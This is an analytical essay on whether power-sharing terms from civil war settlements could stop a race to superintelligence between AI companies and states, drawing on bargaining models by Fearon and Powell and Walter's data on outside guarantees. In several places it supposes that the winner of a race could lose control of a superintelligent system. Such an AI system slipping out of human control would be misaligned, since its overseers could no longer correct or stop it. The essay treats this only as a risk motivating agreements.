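# Power-sharing agreements as a way to stop a race to superintelligence: what civil war settlements suggest

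## The race to superintelligence and the four ways of sharing power

In research on civil wars, power sharing means rules that guarantee each former rival a part in decisions, armed force, territory or wealth. Governments and rebels have written such rules into most recent agreements to end civil wars, and political scientists have compared the agreements to see which ones kept the peace. The companies and states that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are now rivals too. Each wants to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, or at least not to let a rival get there first. If this race endangers everyone, according to a good deal of recent writing, the rivals have a reason to bargain, and power sharing is one bargain they could make.

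### Superintelligence and how near it is

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Writers usually expect it to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go well beyond that, perhaps as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems already do much of the programming for new AI systems, so a better system speeds up work on its successor, and AI may come to speed up chip design and manufacture in the same way. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes much, which would at least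 slow the economic effects.

Forecasters disagree about the date, and several moved it closer in late 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

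Some forecasts are much slower. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI around 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. But one of the survey's short-range forecasts already looks too low. In April and May, the experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. One of Anthropic's models had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much, but they were among the better forecasters.

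These forecasts do not establish a particular year. Lifland and colleagues changed theirs substantially in less than three months, and they could change it again. For an agreement between rivals, the range of dates may matter more than the best guess, because terms that take five years to negotiate would come too late if the earlier forecasts are right. But Mowshowitz warns that a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is also a bad plan.

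### The rivals and what they fear

Only a few companies work at the frontier of AI. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, in China. The American and Chinese governments can pay for the work, restrict it or, in principle, take it over. The term "AI developer" covers both companies and states. There are also many smaller projects. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

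A company's fear of losing the race is partly commercial and partly about who else might win. Rendall and colleagues point out that a developer can reach AGI faster and more easily if it ignores safety, so the riskiest projects have an edge and careful ones feel pressure to cut corners. Even so, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the first large stage in building one, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Such a delay sets the company back and gives its competitors a few extra weeks or months without requiring anything of them in return, so a single firm can keep it up only for so long.

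Governments worry about a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. Nuclear weapons currently protect the United States and China against that, since each could strike back after an attack. Some analysts discussed by Rendall and colleagues think that advanced AI could remove this protection, for instance by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a perfect missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect rivals to steal the technology, so they doubt that a lead would last. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher.

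It is hard to know who is right about this, but it may not matter much here. Leaders who wrongly expect a crippling first strike are still quick to attack in a crisis. Similarly, a government can enter a race because it believes its rival has entered one.

American politicians talk as if the race has begun. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's position is less clear. Rendall and colleagues see little in its public words or conduct to suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have built up the story of a race almost by themselves. Public conduct is weak evidence, however,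 because a government would have good reason to hide such a programme. Even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

Some writers accept that a race is dangerous but recommend winning it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of that time to make its systems safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to do nothing while the United States pulls ahead, and states in China's position have gone to war before. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could tempt a would-be dictator in the United States as easily as one abroad.

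Their deeper objection is that developers do not yet know how to make sure that a system far more capable than themselves will do what they intend, and that a race leaves them less time and money to find out. A developer could therefore come first and lose everything along with its rivals. If that is a serious possibility, the American and Chinese governments and the companies should all prefer an agreement to a race.

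### How civil wars end by agreement

Enemies in a civil war can be in a comparable position, with each side afraid of what the other would do if it won and both worse off for every further year of fighting. Some of these wars end when one side wins, and others end in a negotiated settlement. After a settlement, the parties usually have to go on living in one country, so much of the bargain concerns who will hold power. Bell (2018), in *Political Power-sharing and Inclusion*, describes such agreements as drawing a new "power-map" that makes room for the political and military leaders who fought the war.

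In a recent case, the Philippine government signed a peace agreement on 27 March 2014 with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group on the island of Mindanao, after decades of fighting in which more than 100,000 people had died. The government agreed to create a new autonomous region with its own parliament, admit the rebels' troops to the national army, and give the region a share of the money from its natural resources. Other rebel groups on the island stayed outside the deal and kept fighting. Hoddie (2014), in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*, uses this agreement to introduce power sharing, which has become the standard approach. Mediators now promote it routinely, and the United Nations keeps a power-sharing specialist on its standby team of mediation experts.

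### Four dimensions of power sharing

Hoddie sorts the terms of settlements into four dimensions, following his earlier work with Caroline Hartzell.

Political power sharing gives former enemies a joint role in government institutions. One of the most common methods is proportional representation. A group with a fifth of the votes gets about a fifth of the seats in the legislature, whereas a winner-takes-all system might leave it with none.

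Military power sharing determines who will command and serve in the armed forces. Most settlements that include it merge the armies by taking either the rebels' commanders or a certain share of their troops into the government's force. South Africa's agreement turned an all-white government force into a multiracial one.

Territorial power sharing lets a group govern itself within a region, short of independence. An example is the autonomous region in the Muslim-majority territories of Mindanao.

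Economic power sharing divides wealth or the control of its sources between the groups, on the view that economic grievances often help to start civil wars. The shared resource revenue in the Mindanao agreement is an example. It also shows how one dimension of power sharing can support another, since a regional parliament with no income of its own would have to ask the central government for money each year.

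The boundaries are a little rough, and Bell warns that "power sharing" is hard to define coherently because people use it for so many arrangements. She also notes that the terms of these agreements usually come from bargaining that reflects the balance of power on the battlefield, and seldom from an attempt to design good government. This matters to anyone who hopes to borrow them, since a merged army or a block of reserved seats may have worked in one country partly because of the military balance that produced it.

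The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the idea of power sharing in the 1960s and 1970s, before it was applied to civil wars, by studying peaceful but divided democracies such as Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands. He argued that a minority will trust a democratic state more readily if it has guaranteed representation, because elections alone could leave the majority permanently in power. Bell lists four classic elements of his model: coalition government, proportionality, a veto for minorities and autonomy for each group. The political and territorial dimensions of power sharing descend fairly directly from these. Military power sharing has no real counterpart in Lijphart's work, because the Dutch parties he studied had no armies to merge. Groups that have just stopped fighting each other need to know who will control the weapons before a guaranteed seat in parliament can reassure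 them much.

### From civil wars to AI developers

Most of the evidence behind the comparison with AI comes from three scholars. Barbara Walter, an American political scientist, studied why peace talks fail even when both sides would gain from peace. She attributed much of this failure to the commitment problem, in which at least one side cannot rely on the other to keep the deal later. Caroline Hartzell examined the contents of civil war settlements and treated power sharing as a matter of degree. Matthew Hoddie, her co-author, reports their main result in his 2014 overview. Among settlements reached since the Second World War, those that shared power along more of the four dimensions tended to keep the peace longer.

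Which mix of shared decisions, shared force, autonomy, shared wealth and guarantees from outsiders could lead rival AI developers to accept an agreement instead of racing? Rough counterparts to the terms of civil war settlements are easy to imagine, but it is much harder to say whether they would have the same effect. Developers might hold seats on a joint board, as former enemies do in a parliament, or put computing power under joint control, as former enemies merge their armies.

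Proposals for restraining AI have more often drawn on the control of nuclear weapons than on civil war settlements. Rendall and colleagues mention plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI research that resemble the 1946 American proposals for atomic energy. They expect these plans to meet some of the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy. Unlike the nuclear case, civil wars provide a fair number of agreements in which bitter enemies divided power and then either kept to the terms or went back to war.

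The comparison remains an argument by analogy. Walter, Hartzell and Hoddie studied governments and armed rebels within a single country, and there is no similar record of power-sharing agreements between AI developers to check their findings against. How far their findings apply here depends on whether the conditions that made a settlement term work in a civil war, such as the fear of disarming first, also exist between two laboratories or two nuclear powers.

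## Why rivals refuse deals that both would prefer

Enemies who can foresee roughly how a war would end could agree to those terms at once and avoid the fighting, but they often fail to. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why this happens even when the leaders on both sides are rational and care about the losses, and political scientists have since applied its answer to civil wars. The same puzzle arises if a race to superintelligence endangers all AI developers and they race anyway.

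### The room for a deal

In Fearon's simplest example, two people bargain over $100. They keep the money if they agree how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth an average of $30 to each of them, which is $50 in expected winnings minus the $20 cost. Many splits give each person more than $30, and both would prefer any of these to fighting.

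For states, let the thing in dispute be worth 1 in total. State A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the amounts c_A and c_B, in the same units. Fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share of the prize, x, satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

As long as fighting causes some loss, some deals are better for both sides than fighting. A stronger side can demand more, but its strength does not eliminate these deals.

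The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon thought fairly undemanding. The sides must understand that there is only one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not like gambling for its own sake, and the prize must be divisible. If all three hold, an explanation of a war must show what kept the sides from a deal that both preferred to fighting. It isn't enough that each side wanted to win, or that no world government was there to stop them.

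An AI race may lead to war, or to people losing control of the winning system. Leaders who believe in these risks would prefer a very wide range of deals to racing.

### Secrets and bluffs

One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. Before their war with Japan in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they would win, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had studied Russia's forces closely and knew how much their own untested army had improved. Fearon thinks Japan would have settled if Russia had been willing. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

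AI developers can also hide much of their strength. A rival can photograph a data centre from orbit, but it cannot see how good the algorithms are or what an unreleased model can do. A developer that is ahead may hide its lead for fear of theft or attack, while one that is behind may exaggerate to keep its investors. Suppose that two developers each expect to win with probability 0.7. Ignoring any losses from the race itself, each would want at least 0.7 of the prize, which adds up to 1.4 prizes. No split can satisfy both unless their combined losses from racing would be at least 0.4 of the prize.

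Secrecy explains why conflicts start better than why they last. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) notes that 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. After the first few years, the fighters usually know each other's strength well. The paper also notes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Openness between AI developers would probably make a fair split easier to find, but it could also convince one of them that the other would not keep to any split.

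### Promises that do not bind

Fearon's other main obstacle is the commitment problem, which he illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can rely on it. Traders who meet every week can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him again, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot retaliate. If one side broke an agreement and gained a decisive advantage in AI, the other would be in much the same position.

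Two states may refuse a deal that both would prefer when attacking first brings a large advantage. If A wins with probability p_f when it attacks first and p_s when B does, no agreement is self-enforcing once p_f − p_s exceeds c_A + c_B, the combined costs of war. Fearon doubted that advantages this large have caused many wars on their own. Even in July 1914, he found no leaders who reasoned that one side would want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of workable deals, which leaves less room for error on other issues.

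Fearon thought preventive war was more common. In a preventive war, one side is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so the declining side attacks while it still can. The declining side may fear only the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no invasion and trusts its rival's present intentions. Barbara Walter found a similar problem in civil wars, where rebels have to disarm before they know whether the government will keep its word. Fearon sees a way out in some cases. A rising state can avoid an attack by giving up or transferring some of its new strength, as European powers used to do when they gained territory and compensated their rivals. An AI developer might similarly give a rival computing power or access to a model, provided that the rival can actually use it.

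Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War. He found this explanation less convincing, because states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the bargain. Powell treats such disputes as another commitment problem. If one side had a 60% chance of winning the throne by war, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the destruction of war. They don't do this because the loser of the draw might fight anyway. Similarly, only one developer can reach superintelligence first, and although the resulting wealth and influence can be divided, it would be hard to make the winner share them.

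### When power shifts too fast

Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be before peace becomes impossible. In slightly changed notation, a rising side R and a declining side D share a prize that yields 1 in every period. They can agree on how to split today's prize, but nothing binds them to a future split. Either side can fight at any time, which settles the division for good and wastes part of the prize. The other symbols are:

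- M_R(t) and M_D(t), the value that R and D could each secure by fighting in period t
- δ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of receiving 1 in the next period
- V, the value today of the whole stream of prizes, which is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

R would like to buy D off. It can hand over the whole of today's prize, which is 1. It cannot credibly promise the whole future as well, because in the next period R could fight and secure M_R(t+1), so D will not believe any offer that leaves R with less than that. The most that D can count on is 1 + δ[V − M_R(t+1)]. If D can get more by fighting now, it fights. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's inequality:

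δM_R(t+1) − M_R(t) > V − [M_R(t) + M_D(t)].

Two rivals will fight when one is about to become stronger and the shift in strength is larger than what they would together save by not fighting. This happens even if neither has any secrets and both would prefer a binding deal.

In a simpler version, if both sides are very patient and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, bargaining breaks down once R's chance of victory is due to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, it happens when the rise is more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough to cause war.

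The same condition applies to pre-emptive attacks, since a side that holds its fire gives the other a chance to strike first. It also applies to bargaining over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Powell finds that gradual concessions of this kind need not lead to war, but a single concession that greatly shifts the balance of power can. Two AI developers that trade away chips or model weights would have to worry that a single transfer could shift the balance that much.

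A shift this big is unusual. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that the condition may therefore look suspect, since states can often offset a change in power by spending more on arms. An intelligence explosion is one of the few developments that might produce such a shift within months. If AI improves more slowly, or rivals quickly steal each other's advances, the condition may never hold and ordinary bargaining could be enough.

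### An illustration with numbers

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates, developers A and B compete for a prize worth 1 per period. The discount factor is 0.9, so the stream is worth 10 today. Racing costs each side 1. If both race now, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, so racing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to A and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to B. Together they would waste 2 of the 10.

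Now suppose one side stops and the other cheats by carrying on in secret. The side that stopped has only a 0.1 chance of winning if it starts again, so racing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to it and 8 to the cheat. Powell's inequality then holds whichever side stops. If A stops, the left side is 0.9 × 8 − 3 = 4.2, and if B stops, it is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. Both exceed the 2 that a deal would save, so without a guarantee neither side dares to stop first.

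For both sides to accept a deal, a guarantee would have to make each at least about 78 percent sure that the other will honour it from the second period on. Let q be this probability, and suppose that a side whose rival breaks the deal gets nothing more. Suppose also that A gets all of the first period's prize and a share s of the later prizes, which are worth 9 today. A accepts if 1 + 9sq is at least 5, so sq must be at least 4/9. B gets nothing at first and accepts if 9(1 − s)q is at least 3, so (1 − s)q must be at least 3/9. Adding the two conditions shows that q must be at least 7/9.

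| Chance that the other side honours the deal | Smallest later share A accepts | Largest later share B lets A have |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 67% |
| 90% | 49% | 63% |
| 78% (7/9) | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 89% | 33% |

Shares can make up for a weak guarantee, but only to a point. With an even split of the later prizes, A would need to be 89 percent sure of B. Raising A's share to 57 percent brings this down to 78 percent. Below that, any increase that satisfies A drives B away, and no negotiator can fix the problem by redrawing the split. Giving B some of the first period's prize does not help either, because the total stays the same. (The two sides need not be equally trusting. If A were certain of B, then B could sign with 60 percent confidence in A.)

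A side could stop racing with less confidence that its rival would comply if it had a better chance of winning after the rival cheated. Raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower the required confidence from 78 to about 63 percent. So it matters who keeps which forces or computers under an agreement, as well as who gets the money. A more costly race would also lower the required confidence. If racing cost each side 2 instead of 1, and the chance of winning after the rival cheated stayed at 0.1, the required confidence would be 56 percent.

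### A bargain made before anyone knows the winner

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think developers could make a deal while they do not yet know who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to make such a deal.

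The sure 20 percent and the gamble are worth the same on average, so a state prefers the sure share only if it is risk-averse, meaning that the first part of the prize matters more to it than the last. (If racing is costly, as in the $100 example, even a state that is indifferent to risk gains from a deal.) Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows how much risk aversion can matter, using an example in which two powers each have an even chance of a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree on 5,000 each. If each power values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same to it, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the deal gives each of them.

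With those figures, both powers prefer an even split as long as each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning. A power with a 99 percent chance would still give up nearly 900 of its 10,000 units for certainty. But the gain from a deal is largest at even odds and tends to shrink as the powers learn who is ahead, which is Forethought's main argument for signing early. Forethought adds that a future with two centres of power would probably be better than one under a single ruler, because people could compare the two systems and perhaps move from one to the other.

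Real leaders may not have the logarithmic preferences assumed here. A government that sees coexistence with its rival as a kind of defeat would see little difference between half the world's resources and a tenth. Investors in an AI company may have invested because they wanted a small chance of an enormous return. Secrets can also prevent a deal. A developer that privately knows it is ahead will refuse equal terms, so its rival may take eagerness to sign as evidence of weakness.

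Forethought takes seriously the objection that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. When the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s, most sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limits on how much anyone can sign away, and ways to cancel a deal that was clearly foolish when made. These safeguards make more sense for individuals than for great powers. A winner that wanted to keep everything could use the cancellation clause to declare the original deal a mistake. The argument that such deals harm no outsiders is also doubtful when two governments divide resources that other countries might claim.

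The larger difficulty is holding the winner to the deal. Uncertainty about who will win gives both sides a reason to sign, but it will be gone by the time the winner has to honor the terms. Forethought proposes that the two powers could grow in step, each ready to retaliate if the other pulls ahead. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single act of cheating can be decisive, which would avoid the gunslingers' problem of one shot settling the contest. Another proposal is to agree for a limited time, say 20 years, and then negotiate again. A time limit makes the deal easier to sign, but both sides may race to be stronger when the term ends. Forethought also considers AI systems that would enforce the terms. It is more hopeful than not that a deal could hold, but calls deals between major powers the least tractable of those it examines.

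### Whether racing defeats itself

Some writers think that no bargain over the winnings is necessary, because informed states should not want to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs of those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these same beliefs imply that racing risks war, loss of control and dictatorship. The bigger the lead an American project promises, the more reason China has to attack it before it is finished, and the less time the project's engineers will have to learn how to control the system.

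Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. For their argument to work, a state that races alone must get 2 and the other 0, but their printed table reverses these two numbers. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification could be enough.

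The figure is one in nine here and seven in nine in the earlier illustration because the two examples value successful cheating differently. Katzke and Futerman score it 2 out of 10 because they expect a victory to bring disaster, while the earlier example scored it 8. A government that trusts its engineers to control the system will put the value closer to 8, and Katzke and Futerman's assumptions do not establish how likely loss of control is. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational for a state that only wants to survive. The state sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back.

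Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for both kinds of government. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both, a figure that they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × L − 1.

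C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and a safe loser gets 1 − W. A racing state's safety level, s, is 0.85. L is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is.

Suppose two equally capable states compete, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. Under the formula, both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Each will pause regardless of its rival only if that ratio is at least about 8.9. Between these thresholds, both prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. If the loser still gets 0.3 of the prize, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. A reliable promise to share the gains would also lower it, so sharing still matters alongside the case for a moratorium.

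When one side has a clear lead, the two sides pause at different values of C. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both make the same choice, it pauses once C is above about 1, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to catch up.

The model assumes that pausing removes the danger completely and that one of the two players still goes on to win safely. These assumptions favor a pause, since nobody knows whether a real one would produce a safe system. The model also has only two players, who know how far apart they are and choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a stable pause less likely. They argue that leaders increasingly fear a catastrophe, citing open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes set up since 2023, but this evidence doesn't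 show that a head of government would put C at 1.6.

Fearon was sceptical that a lack of trust alone could explain why rivals refuse such deals. He thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach an understanding by talking if both wanted to hold back and needed only to be sure of each other. On that view, a race that continues after serious talks would suggest that at least one government still hopes to win.

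## What outside guarantees did in civil war settlements

Many civil wars have continued after serious talks, and Barbara Walter thinks this often happened even though neither side still hoped to win. For *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997), she studied the civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 and found that some governments and rebels went back to fighting after settling the issues that divided them. In her view, the commitment problem kept them from making peace, and the only way around it was usually an outside guarantee, meaning a third party's promise to protect the signatories and punish whoever breaks the agreement.

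### Why sincere enemies refuse to disarm

States that make peace with each other keep their armies. They can withdraw behind their borders, set up buffer zones and watch each other's troops. If one of them cheats, the other may have to fight again. That risk is tolerable because the cheated state will be roughly as strong as before and may have used the pause to resupply.

A government and rebels who make peace have to share a state, which eventually needs a single army. Each side must send its soldiers home or put them under joint command, and hand over the territory it holds. But those soldiers and that territory were also its means of punishing the other side for breaking the deal. Between signing and full implementation, a side that has disarmed can neither enforce the treaty nor survive an attack. Rebels may believe that the government means well today and still refuse to sign, because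 the government will be strongly tempted to cheat once they are defenceless. If they do sign, they have reason to treat every small violation as the start of an attack.

Walter doubts that the two sides could design a safer transition by themselves, for instance by disarming in small matching steps. Small steps only postpone the moment when a side can no longer defend itself, and an opponent who plans to cheat can wait for that moment. The new police and courts are untested, and many of their members fought in the war. Even a disarmament plan that is 95 percent safe leaves a 5 percent risk that could mean annihilation. A side therefore needs much more confidence than the 78 percent in the earlier numerical example, where a betrayed side only got nothing more.

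A third party can help by ensuring that an attack during the transition would leave the attacker worse off. The enemies have to trust this guarantor even if they don't trust each other, and Walter sets three conditions for that. The guarantor needs an interest of its own in the peace, such as an alliance, investments or an old colonial tie. It needs enough force to punish either side. It also has to show its resolve, for example by stationing troops where any attack would hit them. Walter expects multilateral organisations to find this harder than single states, since hesitation by any member will alarm the people who are about to disarm.

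An outside guarantee doesn't help if one side prefers fighting to every deal on offer. Walter considers a guarantee necessary in most cases but never sufficient.

### The record of 41 civil wars

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. Walter lists 41 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and the two sides held formal talks in 17 of them. She counted a settlement as successful only if both sides had really bargained over it, the opposition survived as an organisation, and the war stopped for at least five years.

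She graded the guarantees by what the outsider committed. In a weak guarantee, a foreign leader or a direct envoy publicly promised to intervene if the treaty broke down, but did not have to send troops. A moderate guarantee required at least 500 soldiers on the ground before implementation began, and a strong one at least 10,000.

| Outside guarantee | Civil wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
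| None | 35 | 2 (Colombia 1958, Yemen 1970) |
| Weak | 1 | 1 (Sudan 1972) |
| Moderate | 3 | 3 (Dominican Republic 1965, Zimbabwe 1979, Nicaragua 1989) |
| Strong | 2 | 2 (Lebanon 1958 and 1976) |

The first row slightly overstates the benefit of guarantees, because in 24 of its 35 wars the sides never held serious talks. Among the 17 wars with talks, all six with a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one.

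Colombia and Yemen fit Walter's argument better than they seem to. Neither war involved two organised armies that could launch a surprise attack. In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting, and the national army largely stayed out of it. The royalists in Yemen had no regular army and had to negotiate with tribal sheikhs before every large operation. Once the leaders had agreed, they could buy the loyalty of the Colombian generals or the Yemeni tribes, and nobody had to go through a dangerous disarmament. Colombia's two parties also agreed to divide political posts equally and take turns at the presidency, so each knew exactly how much power it would have. Of the cases in Walter's data, Colombia comes closest to a peace based on power sharing alone.

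Other factors explained success less well than outside guarantees did. Long and deadly wars were more likely to end in a settlement, but among the 17 wars with talks, neither length nor deaths had any noticeable relation to success. Long, deadly fighting seems to have brought enemies into talks without getting them to a lasting deal. A military stalemate did help, but its correlation with success in these 17 wars was 0.49, compared with 0.78 for a guarantee. Only half of the successful settlements had a mediator. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others.

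Enemies rarely favored splitting the country and keeping an army each. This is awkward for the theory, because if the danger lies in merging armies, a split should appeal to both sides. Only one of the seven separatist wars ended in a settlement, in Sudan, where the south accepted self-government within the existing state. Walter suggests that governments refuse to give up territory because it would make them look weak to other challengers.

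### Strong terms and weak guarantees

In the six guaranteed settlements, a weak guarantee was enough when the former enemies shared power extensively, but a large foreign army was needed when the treaty had few terms on who would hold power. This is the most useful pattern for anyone choosing a mix of terms.

Sudan had the weakest guarantee and some of the most detailed terms. The southern rebels delayed signing the Addis Ababa agreement of 1972 until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally assured them that his government was committed to their security and that returning fighters would not suffer reprisals. The agreement gave the south its own regional government, with enough tax revenue to survive without help from the richer north. It also divided the army's southern command equally between northern and southern officers and soldiers. These terms would have left the south with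 money, an administration and armed men if the north had broken its word.

Lebanon was at the other extreme. Its 1958 settlement created a four-member cabinet, split evenly between the government and the opposition, and did little else to divide power. About 14,000 American troops backed it. The 1976 agreement dealt only with military and security matters, not the political and religious disputes, and Syria sent a force of 30,000.

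The other three settlements had extensive internal terms and moderate outside guarantees. In Nicaragua, the Contra rebels received 23 self-governing zones, covering a fifth of the country, which they could police themselves. The Sandinistas lost the election that followed, but one of their leaders stayed in command of the army. The outside guarantee was a force of 260 unarmed United Nations (UN) peacekeepers and 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers.

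Six cases are too few to establish what caused what. Rebels with a weak guarantor may bargain harder for protection inside the country, or a large foreign army may let both sides avoid working out difficult terms. Either way, Walter found that protections inside the country could not always replace an outside guarantee. During the Nigerian civil war, the government offered the Ibo an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas. The Ibo did not believe the offer, which no outsider had guaranteed.

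Both ends of the scale also look worse over a longer period. Walter's five-year test counts Sudan as a success, but the peace there collapsed in 1983, after eleven years. Fortna (2004) cites this collapse in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* to argue against fixed cut-offs. Fortna's own list dates peace in Lebanon from 1991, fifteen years after the settlement that Walter counts. A foreign army can hold enemies apart while their dispute continues. Detailed terms can last longer, but an emperor's personal promise helps little once he has lost power or interest.

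### The Lancaster House agreement, term by term

Zimbabwe, then called Rhodesia, had a white minority government under Ian Smith, although Black Zimbabweans made up about 97 percent of the population. The Patriotic Front, the rebel alliance, demanded majority rule. Britain, the former colonial power, hosted the talks at Lancaster House in London in 1979. The Patriotic Front could expect to do well in a free election, but its fighters first had to survive the months before the vote, with the government's forces still in place. The whites had more to fear after the vote.

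The central political term was an election in which every adult had one vote. Several other terms protected the rebels before the election. White civilians had to surrender their large stock of private weapons, the government had to disband certain military and paramilitary units, and a new civil police force would take over. South African troops in the country were not to interfere. The rebels would gather at assembly points near the areas where they had been operating and far from Rhodesian army bases. Many of these points were close to Mozambique or Zambia, so the fighters could escape across the border if attacked.

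For the period after the election, whites received a fifth of the seats in the lower house, nearly seven times their share of the population. They kept control of the air force and most of the richest land, and South African forces could remain. They could also keep their British citizenship alongside the new one. Walter considers dual citizenship their most important protection because it gave them somewhere to go.

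The Patriotic Front still would not sign until Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place. Robert Mugabe, who led the rebels in Walter's account, later called the soldiers at the assembly points "really vital", because they kept Rhodesian and South African forces from attacking. In 1977 he had said he would rather control the army and let Smith have every seat in parliament than the other way round. Smith had taken a similar view of the police and army a year earlier.

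Much of what the two sides obtained was a way out if the deal failed, such as a nearby border, a second passport or an air force. These terms made it less dangerous for each side to misjudge the other's intentions, though they gave neither any extra say in joint decisions.

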